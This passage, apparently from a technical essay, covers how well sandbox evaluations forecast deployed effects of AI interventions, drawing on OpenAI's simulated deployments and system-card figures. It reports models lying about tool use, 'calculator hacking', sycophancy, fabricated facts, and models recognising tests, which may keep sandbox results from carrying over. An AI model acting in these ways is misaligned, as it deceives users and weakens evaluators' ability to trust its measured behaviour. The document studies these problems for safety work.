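Suppose a new intervention gains 3 points in the sandbox. Past interventions gained 0.5 points there on average and 0.05 points in deployment. The corrected slope is 0.465/4, or 0.116, so the obvious forecast is

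0.05 + 0.116 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.34 points.

This is too high. The slope describes how deployment effects vary with true sandbox effects, but the 3 points are a measured effect, and a measurement so far above the average is probably partly luck. With a reliability of 0.8, the true effect behind such a result is, on average, 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.5 points. The forecast is then

0.05 + 0.116 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.28 points.

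A developer can easily miss this step after correcting the record, because it seems to put back the noise that the correction removed. In this example it does, since the uncorrected slope gives the right forecast when the new test is as noisy as the old ones. The correction matters when the new test is more or less precise than the old ones. The table applies Schultzberg's formulas to a 3-point gain measured with various standard errors.

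| Standard error of the new sandbox result | Forecast in deployment | Chance of no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 points | 4% |
| 0.5 points | 0.32 points | 5% |
| 1 point | 0.28 points | 10% |
| 2 points | 0.20 points | 22% |

A developer who forgets to account for the noise in a result with a standard error of 1 point will use the first row. Their forecast will be about a fifth too high, and they will estimate the risk at less than half its actual size.

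### A rule for shipping, rejecting or testing

Schultzberg turns these probabilities into a rule. The developer chooses the largest acceptable chance of a mistake, such as 10%. The developer then ships an intervention without a live test if the chance that it fails to help in deployment is at most 10%, rejects it if the chance that it would help is at most 10%, and live-tests the rest.

In the example, the developer ships changes with gains of at least 2.94 points and rejects those with losses of at least 3.02 points. About 5% of the shipped changes fail to help, which is below the 10% limit because most of them have gains well above the threshold. If the developer ignored the noise in the new result, the threshold would drop to 2.16 points, where the real chance of a mistake is 17%.

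The rule saves few live tests unless the link is strong:

| True squared correlation | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Rejected | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

These figures assume that the developer knows the true variances and covariance. In simulations where the developer had to estimate them from a record of 100 past interventions, with a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that fail to help, the average share was 3.3%. But one record in five produced a rule that broke the limit, and under the worst rule 17% of shipped changes failed to help. With 400 past interventions, 6% of records produced a rule that broke the limit.

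The rule depends only on the sign of the effect, so a slight deterioration counts the same as a severe one. A developer more worried about large harms could, for instance, allow at most a 1% chance of losing more than 0.2 points, which would raise the shipping threshold in this example to 3.2 points. That threshold depends on the tail of the assumed normal distribution, and 200 past interventions provide very little evidence about the tail.

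### A sandbox that predicted almost nothing

Schultzberg also applied the method to the Upworthy headline archive, where Persson and colleagues found that raw model predictions recovered 39% of a human effect. Schultzberg had the same model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. The sandbox effect was the difference in average rating between two headlines for the same article, and the deployment effect was the difference in their click rates.

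Across 183 pairs of headlines, the ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and the clicks 0.74, so noise could not have hidden a strong link between them. The squared correlation, corrected for noise, was 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline at 10% risk. No headline could gain that much, so every change went to a live test.

The result shows that a precise sandbox can be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome, and that the rule can detect this. It doesn't show that language models can't predict clicks, because the model was rating clarity, and a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. Schultzberg also divided the headline pairs into ten classes by type of change, but with 9 to 27 pairs in each, no class gave clear evidence of a link in either direction.

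### Pooling unlike interventions

A developer with few interventions of each kind will be tempted to combine them. Suppose prompt edits change both the sandbox score and the outcome by −3 points on average, while model swaps change both by +3. Within each class, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Pooling adds the variation between the two averages:

- pooled covariance = 0 + 3 × 3 = 9
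- each pooled variance = 1 + 9 = 10
- pooled squared correlation = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The developer can use the sandbox to tell a model swap from a prompt edit, but not to tell a good prompt edit from a bad one, which is what they need to know. In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg pooled a class of interventions with a squared correlation of 0.72 and one with 0.02. When the shipping rule from the pooled record was used on the second class with a 5% limit, it shipped changes that failed to help 10.6% of the time.

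How well offline scores predict live results can depend heavily on the class of intervention. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Meta, where a classifier scored an AI assistant's replies by how likely the user was to return within six hours. The paper compares these scores with the results of live experiments on engagement. In the eight most recent experiments, the classifier made 40 confident predictions about pairs of models in the same capability tier. Of these, 23 matched a clear live result and none had the wrong sign. When the models came from different tiers, 31 of its 32 confident predictions had the wrong sign.

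Li and colleagues had built and finalised a composite score that also used the difference in tier before those experiments ran. It made 75 confident predictions: 58 were right, none had the wrong sign, and the other 17 had no clear live result to match. They decided to analyse the tiers separately only after seeing the results, but the reversal had also appeared in the previous five experiments. The composite was not clearly better than the raw classifier at comparing models in the same tier, which is what developers do when choosing between versions of one model.

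A developer should therefore define the classes before estimating, and check that the slope is similar across them. This check won't reveal a division that nobody has thought of. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, an unidentified fifth of interventions followed a weaker relationship. The corrected squared correlation was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%.

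A new intervention can also belong to a different class from past ones because users react to it differently. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change their prompts in response to a new model, so a comparison on fixed prompts can't by itself predict the result of a live test. A link learned from past interventions accounts for this only if users adapted to them in much the same way as they will adapt to the new one.

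### Records that contain only the survivors

Most companies run a live test only if the sandbox result looks promising, so their records leave out the interventions that failed the screen. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a support agent at the bank Nubank. The developers deployed ten variants and found that those with fewer failures in offline tests also had more satisfied customers. They treat this as validation of their offline tests, but they had used those tests to discard unpromising variants, and they kept adding features to later versions. When both measures tend to improve as features are added, they will be correlated even if the offline gain from a particular feature doesn't predict its effect on customers.

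Selecting a narrow range of values usually weakens a correlation, so a developer might expect a screened record to understate the link. After noise correction, it can do the opposite. In an example of Schultzberg's, true effects have a variance of 1, the sampling variance is 0.5 and the true squared correlation is 0.60. If only interventions with above-average sandbox results enter the record, then:

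- the recorded variance of sandbox effects falls from 1.5 to 0.545
- subtracting the sampling variance of 0.5 leaves 0.045
- the corrected squared correlation is about 2.4, which is impossible

The software then moves the estimate to the nearest possible value, and the developer sees a correlation of 1. A statistical model that includes the screening rule can correct the estimate, but only if someone knows the rule. Informal decisions about what looked promising would be hard to reconstruct.

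### Errors shared by the proxy and the outcome

The correction does not adjust the covariance because it assumes that the two sampling errors are unrelated. If a developer grades the same live sessions that supply the outcome, an unusually easy batch of sessions will improve both the grades and the measured outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the corrected squared correlation from about 0.60 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. At an error correlation of 0.5, 11.6% of shipped changes failed to help, exceeding the 10% limit.

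Companies have studied this problem for years because they often judge product changes by a fast proxy, such as clicks, instead of a slow outcome, such as whether customers stay. They usually measure both on the same users, so the errors in the two measurements can be correlated. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) simulate a case in which the true effects correlate at 0.2, the errors correlate at 0.7, and the errors have twice the variance of the true effects. The recorded effects then correlate at 0.53. They separate the true effects from the errors by fitting a statistical model to all the past experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) proves that, given enough experiments, a developer can recover the covariance of the true effects even if every experiment is noisy.

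Earlier work also disagrees about what makes a proxy good. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) treats sensitivity and correlation with the long-term outcome as two goals to trade off. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine them in one number:

proxy quality = correlation of true effects × √reliability of the proxy in the new test

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the new test. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and a reliability of 0.25 in a small test, while proxy B has a correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.54, so B is better. In a test a hundred times larger, both reliabilities are close to 1 and A is better. The same would be true of sandboxes, where a developer chooses between a realistic but expensive test and a cheap one that can be run thousands of times.

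Tripuraneni and colleagues' best combination of proxies had a quality of only 0.30 on 307 live experiments at Google. Under their model, if effects average zero, a proxy of that quality matches the sign of the true effect about 60% of the time.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, questions whether removing shared error helps when the aim is to rank proxies. In one example, proxy A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the outcome's, and shared error adds another 1.0. For proxy B, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The recorded covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the exact shared error leaves 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2, but the noise from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so the developer would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two proxies as dependably.

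This argument applies only if better proxies also have more shared error. Provenzano tested that on 262 experiments and 69 proxies at the online retailer Zalando by measuring each proxy's effect on one half of the customers and the effect on profit on the other half. This removes shared error without estimating it. Proxies that tracked profit well by this measure also tended to have more shared error, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on the same record:

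| Method | Pairs of proxies ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Correct only for noise in the proxy | 85% |
| No correction | 82% |
| Remove all shared error and rescale | 64% |

When Provenzano removed shared error from the simulated world, the uncorrected method fell to 60%. The methods ranked similarly on held-out real experiments and in simulation, but no single difference on the real experiments was statistically significant. The profit effects had a reliability of only 0.10, and a few were so large that the 262 experiments had an effective sample size of about ten in a typical fit.

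Provenzano's result is compatible with Schultzberg's method because ranking and forecasting are different tasks. A covariance inflated by shared error may still rank the best proxy first, but it would make forecasts too large and lead developers to ship interventions too readily. A sandbox that uses its own tasks should also share little sampling error with live users. For a developer choosing among several sandboxes, the more relevant problem is that using the same data to choose a winner and estimate its benefit exaggerates the benefit. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that splitting each experiment's data removes this exaggeration, but adding experiments doesn't. At Zalando, the apparent value of the uncorrected ranking was 0.56 when the same customers were used for both steps and 0.25 when different customers were used.

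Once a live test has started, the developer can combine its result with the sandbox forecast, as *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) recommends. Suppose the intervention with the 3-point sandbox gain shows a loss of 0.10 points in a live test, with a standard error of 0.30. Under Schultzberg's model, the sandbox forecast is a gain of 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of a 0.15-point gain.

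### Losing sight of the link once changes ship untested

Once a developer follows the shipping rule, it gets live results only for interventions in the middle range, between −3.02 and 2.94 points in the example, and learns nothing more about those it ships on sandbox evidence alone. If large sandbox gains stopped helping users, for instance because the team had learned to satisfy the grader, the record might not show this.

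Schultzberg simulated this failure with 150 candidate interventions per period. From the seventh period on, true sandbox gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. The developer kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help, above the 10% limit. Monitoring the interventions that still went to live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The remedy is to audit a random share of the changes that the rule would ship untested, by withholding each from some users and comparing outcomes. When the developer audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods. Harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. The selection must be random, because a team that audits only the changes it doubts won't learn how the rest perform. Audits needn't delay a release, because the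 comparison can run while most users have the change.

### Whether safety interventions are numerous and alike enough

Some safety work produces a record of past interventions suitable for learning the link between sandbox and deployment effects. A developer may adjust a system prompt or a filter's threshold dozens of times a year, and outcomes such as wrongly refused requests are common enough to measure in a live test. The interventions also resemble one another, so a link learned from past ones plausibly applies to the next.

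Learning the link from past interventions is much less promising for training against deception or sabotage. A developer may have a dozen such interventions, many of them of new kinds and applied to different models. Even if the sandbox and deployment effects of all twelve were measured perfectly and had a squared correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval for that squared correlation would run from 0.13 to 0.87. Developers also rarely release a version that looks more dangerous in the sandbox, so the record will mostly contain interventions that did not look more dangerous there.

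Deployment effects are hard to measure reliably when the outcome is rare. Suppose false reports occur in 0.1% of real sessions, and past interventions changed that rate by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02 points. With 100,000 perfectly labelled sessions in each arm, the standard error of each deployment effect is 0.014 points and the reliability is 0.67. With the earlier coding grader, which flags 5% of honest sessions, the standard error is about 0.12 points and the reliability is 0.03. If the sandbox reliability is 0.8, a true squared correlation of 0.60 would then appear as 0.014. Subtracting the noise variance wouldn't fix this, because even with 200 interventions, the standard error of the measured effects' variance would be more than three times the true variance.

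The rule's fallback of sending uncertain cases to a live test is also less safe for safety interventions than for headlines, where the test loses only a few clicks. Testing an uncertain safety intervention live may expose users to the harm it was supposed to prevent. Audits would be slow too. A team that ships two such changes a year and audits 40% of them will complete about one audit every 15 months.

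Combining these interventions with routine prompt edits would make the record longer but repeat the pooling mistake. For rare and serious behaviour, a developer can use past interventions to look for obvious failures, such as a sandbox gain that disappeared in deployment, but they are unlikely to justify a numerical forecast and even less likely to justify shipping without other evidence.

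## Checking sandbox forecasts against real traffic

A developer with too few past interventions to learn a general link can still check each sandbox forecast against what happens after release. The check has five steps:

1. Before release, write down the forecast rate of each behaviour, with the uses and the period it covers.
2. Freeze the grader, including its instructions and settings.
3. After release, run the frozen grader on a random sample of real outputs from that period.
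4. Compare the measured rate with the forecast and with a simple rival, such as a forecast of no change.
5. Work out how much of the error came from the sandbox and how much from a change in traffic.

A developer who skips the second step may have nothing to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published less than three months later, forecasts 8.6 for GPT-5.6. Yet when OpenAI simulated both models with its newer pipeline, their harassment rates did not differ significantly, so most of the drop must have come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that these changes made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. A developer who needs a better grader can avoid this problem by running the old and new graders side by side for one release.

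### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a check of such forecasts for three successive upgrades of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with the older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the newer model write the next reply. A language-model grader then labelled the reply for 20 behaviours, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The forecast for each behaviour was the share of simulated replies that showed it. After release, the same grader labelled real replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations in total.

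The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026. They improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but did part of the work after release.

The main baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in launch decisions. It covered nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons across the three upgrades. In 13 of these, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

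This is encouraging, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, which would happen one time in 32 if each method were equally likely to be right. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not have predicted a change in either direction.

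A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. In the 12 comparisons where the simulation showed a change of at least 1.5 times, it predicted the direction correctly in 10. This last figure is more useful for deciding whether to believe a simulated change.

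### The forecast of no change

A developer can also forecast that every behaviour's rate will be the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but found no support for it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

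The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours and large forecast errors, so the result depended on a few behaviours. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
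| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, by a factor of about 21. The forecast was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, when in fact it tripled.

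Across all three upgrades, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is a poor measure of how well the simulation predicts the effect of an upgrade, because some behaviours are common and others rare regardless of the upgrade. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The forecast and real *changes* in log rate correlate at only about 0.4, or 0.7 without calculator hacking. Even these figures may be too high, because errors in GPT-5.2's measured rate affect both changes.

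### Splitting the error between environment and traffic

A simulated rate can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because users bring the new model different conversations. To separate these errors after release, the developer runs the new model again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. Then

real rate / forecast = (real rate / new simulated rate) × (new simulated rate / forecast).

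The first ratio measures the environment error, since the model and the conversations come from the same deployment. The second measures the traffic error, since only the source of the conversations differs. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the new simulation gives 20 and the real rate is 15. The change in traffic doubled the simulated rate, and the environment overstated the real rate by a third. Together, these errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5.

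In the GPT-5.4 study, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for at least a factor of 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

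Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure the environment error by simulating the current model on its own traffic and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

The company now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulated harassment rate went from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000, while the real rate went from 56.0 to 63.4. The simulated rates were 33% and 42% too low, but the forecast of a 3% fall was only 16 percentage points from the real 13% rise. The comparison works only if the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

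Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Giving an unreleased model live access could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model as a simulator, imitating the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The method later predicted that seriously misaligned actions would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 in internal coding work, and OpenAI reports similar increases in real internal use.

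The traffic error is hard to estimate because rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt contributed to this drift. Comparing production rates before and after a release therefore measures the deployment effect imperfectly. If the developer can randomly assign users to the old and new models during the release, both models will receive the same traffic and updates.

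### Agreement between measurements made by one grader

Using the same grader before and after release keeps grader changes from affecting the comparison. But if the grader makes the same mistakes both times, the forecast and the measurement can agree and both be wrong.

A grader with a specificity of 99.98% will flag about 20 of every 100,000 replies for a behaviour that never occurs, both in the simulation and after release. The forecast will look perfect, although every flag is a mistake. This false-positive rate is higher than the measured production rates of 10 of the 20 behaviours in the GPT-5.4 study. A grader with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 50% would also make the forecast match the measured rate perfectly, but both would be half the true rate.

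Williams and colleagues state that their rates come from fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but this doesn't show that the graders are specific enough for such rare behaviours. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing its grader to wrongly flag replies for fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than for the other. To estimate the true rates, people would have to check flagged and unflagged replies from both the simulation and production.

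### Whether the models recognised the simulation

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or an evaluation, to find out whether the simulation looked like a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from six conventional sets of tests. The model also reasoned, unprompted, about oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests.

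Later simulations of coding work have been less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of two models on 54,218 internal tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Allowing only for chance, the reduction is between about 30% and 70%. But some of it may not carry over to real use, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra's 9.6% is about 5,200 tasks, far more than the 39-flag difference between the models.

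### A version that outsiders can run

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. For each of three newer models, they regenerated the last reply in 100,000 conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, which is the usual situation for outsiders. An auditor could use such data to find behaviours that are far more common than a company reports, but it would be a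 poor way to estimate the effect of an intervention that cuts a rate by a third.

### Published sandbox effects beside production effects

For a few interventions, OpenAI has published both a sandbox result and a production result, so their effects can be compared directly. The first four rows of the table use OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. The comparison for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) is between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, and its production figures come from early A/B tests. The deception comparisons are between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and their production measure is the raw flag rate in production-like conversations.

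The last three rows compare ChatGPT's default model after an update on 3 October 2025 with the version of 15 August. The production figures and the self-harm test scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the other test scores come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Behaviour | Sandbox, before and after | Sandbox reduction | Production reduction |
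|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (average score) | 0.145 to 0.052 | 64% | 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) |
| Deception in impossible coding tasks | 47% to 17% | 64% | 56% |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% to 11% | 82% | 56% |
| Deception about missing images | 87% to 9% | 90% | 56% |
| Poor responses to psychosis or mania | 72.7% to 7.4% | 90% | 65% |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% | 95% | about 80% |
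| Poor responses about self-harm or suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |

Every behaviour became less common in both settings, so the sandboxes got the direction right. Comparing the percentage reductions understates how wrong they were about size. In the psychosis and mania tests, 10% of the original failures remained after the update, compared with 35% in production. A developer who applied the sandbox reduction to the old production rate would have forecast a failure rate less than a third of the real one.

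OpenAI also had clinicians rate responses to difficult conversations, and they found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. The production reductions in the table are relative to the August version of GPT-5, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

### Whether the gaps look like attenuation

If measurement error had shrunk the sandbox effects, production reductions would tend to be larger than sandbox reductions. They are larger for sycophancy and slightly larger for self-harm. A small error could explain the gap for sycophancy. If the grader added the same amount, between 0.010 and 0.021, to both models' average scores, the true reduction would be 69 to 75%. But the sandbox figure is an average score and the production figure is a prevalence, so the two could differ even without error.

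The self-harm comparison is weaker still. The production figure includes the effects of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. Two narrower sets of self-harm tests in OpenAI's addendum show reductions of only 47% and 44%, so the size of the gap depends on which tests we choose.

In the other five comparisons, the sandbox showed the larger reduction. Attenuation in the sandbox can't explain that, but grading error in production might explain some of it. If the deception monitor's false-positive rate was the same for both models, the true production reduction could be about 70%, as the earlier correction showed. That would be more than the 64% in the coding tests but less than the 82% and 90% in the other two.

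Training on similar tasks is a more natural explanation for the deception results. The three tests closely match tasks in which OpenAI had rewarded the model for admitting failure, which included coding tasks it couldn't complete, tasks with broken tools and requests with missing information, such as missing images. Deception in ordinary use also takes other forms, and the new model did worse than the old one on one of these, leaving out required citations. Sycophancy is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI used the sycophancy score as a training reward and sycophancy still fell more in production. The improvement may have carried over because the training conversations were representative of real use.

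Selecting hard prompts can also exaggerate an effect. OpenAI built its tests for sensitive conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two kinds of conversation are equally common. The old model fails in 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while the new model fails in 2% of the first and 10% of the second, so both fail in 6% of conversations overall. If the developer collects conversations in which the old model failed, five-sixths will be of the first kind. On fresh runs of those conversations, the old model will fail 8.7% of the time and the new one 3.3%. Failures will appear to have fallen by 62%, although the overall rate has not changed. To avoid this, the developer can select prompts using the failures of both versions, or those of an unrelated model.

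The simulated deployments show how easily a selection effect can be mistaken for attenuation. Among the 12 large real changes whose direction the simulation predicted correctly, the simulated change was smaller than the real one 10 times. But these cases were selected because their measured real changes were large. Among the 12 comparisons selected for large simulated changes, the real change was smaller or went the other way 7 times. Chance alone tends to make the change used for selection look larger than the other, so a developer should not scale up the next simulated effect to correct for supposed shrinkage.

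The table as a whole doesn't support a common correction factor either. Dividing each sandbox reduction by a reliability of 0.8 would raise the sycophancy reduction to 80%, above both production figures, and the emotional-reliance reduction to 119%, which is impossible.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A developer who can run a small number of real trials can use them to correct the sandbox's forecasts directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots with a method called SureSim. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, using a simulator in place of the grader and real trials in place of human labels.

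Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The developer picks 60 of the tasks at random and runs them for real. The agent succeeds in 45 of these in simulation (75%) and 39 in reality (65%). The simulated success rate is 10 points too high on these tasks, so the estimated real success rate for all 1,000 is 70% − 10 points = 60%. The real trials alone would have given a higher estimate, 65%, because the 60 tasks happened to be easier than average.

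Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They ran 60 trials both on the robot and in simulation, and then added hundreds more in simulation alone. The gain depended on how well real and simulated scores correlated across the paired trials:

| Robot controller and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
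| General-purpose, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first controller, the 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last case, the researchers had left out the hardest starting position. The robot then succeeded more consistently, and the simulator couldn't predict the remaining differences.

More simulation helps only up to a point. It removes the uncertainty in the simulated average, but the correction still rests on 60 real trials. If real and simulated scores vary equally,

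variance of (real − simulated) = 2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of real scores.

The correlation must then exceed 0.5 for this method to beat using the real trials alone. The developer can raise the correlation by reducing noise in the simulator. The researchers did this by averaging 20 simulated runs around each real starting position, which required no extra real trials.

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the real trials are a random sample of the situations of interest and that the extra simulations come from the same population. The experiments met these assumptions only approximately, because the 120 or so real objects and the 2,100 simulated ones came from different collections. SureSim also estimates only one system's performance at a time. To estimate an intervention's effect, the developer needs paired trials with and without it, since the simulator may overestimate one version's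 performance more than the other's.

An AI developer could apply this by giving the new version to a small random share of users and replaying their requests in the sandbox. This would work for common outcomes such as task success. But if a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of sessions, 6,000 real sessions would contain only about six cases, too few to correct the sandbox estimate precisely.

### Rare harms and new uses

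OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it will occur about 100 times if the service handles a billion. Developers can oversample risky conversations and then reweight the results to match normal traffic, but they have to know which conversations are risky.

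Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and concluded that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A new kind just below that rate could still occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies. The conclusion also assumes that their automated audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is one retrospective test, in which the audit found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment.

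Replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviour in familiar situations, but it can't show what people will do with a new capability. If a model gains access to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversation will contain a request to move money. The GPT-5.4 study also left out business accounts, use through other companies' software and conversations with file attachments, so its results don't directly apply to them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

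For new uses, a developer can first release the capability to a small group and seed the next simulation with that group's conversations. This is reasonable if the likely failures are minor and reversible. If failures could cause severe harm, even a small release may be too dangerous. The developer must then rely on targeted stress tests, which can show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how often it will occur.

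## Setting bounds when no correction is justified

A developer cannot defend a single corrected value if they have no validation sample, if they suspect that the grader treats the two arms differently, or if the behaviour is too rare to appear in real traffic. The data and some modest assumptions can still rule out part of the range, and the remaining values form the identified set. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this uncertainty from chance because a larger sample does not remove it. Stronger assumptions narrow the set but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

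### The identified set for one rate

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without any limit on a grader's errors, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A grader that flagged 13.5% of sessions at random would produce the same data whether every session contained a false report or none did. Adding more graders doesn't help by itself, because they may all make the same mistakes. A minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity do help:

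- highest possible rate = observed rate / minimum sensitivity
- lowest possible rate = (observed rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

Suppose the developer of the coding agent can justify a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.93 for the grader. The observed rate of 13.5% then implies a true rate between 7.0% and 15.9%, and the observed 9.25% implies one between 2.4% and 10.9%. The intervention could therefore have lowered the true rate by as much as 13.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.9. Both extremes require the grader's accuracy to differ between the two arms. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, the fall is between 4.25 and 5.4 points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the possibility that they differ.

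A second grader with its own limits on sensitivity and specificity can narrow the range for a single rate. If it flags 7% of the sessions without the intervention, with a sensitivity of at least 0.60 and a specificity of at least 0.99, the true rate is between 6.1% and 11.7%. The true rate must lie within both graders' ranges, so it is between 7.0% and 11.7%, even if the graders make the same mistakes. In a toxicity-labelling example with three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by tracking which model gave each label instead of counting votes.

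### A grader whose accuracy may differ between arms

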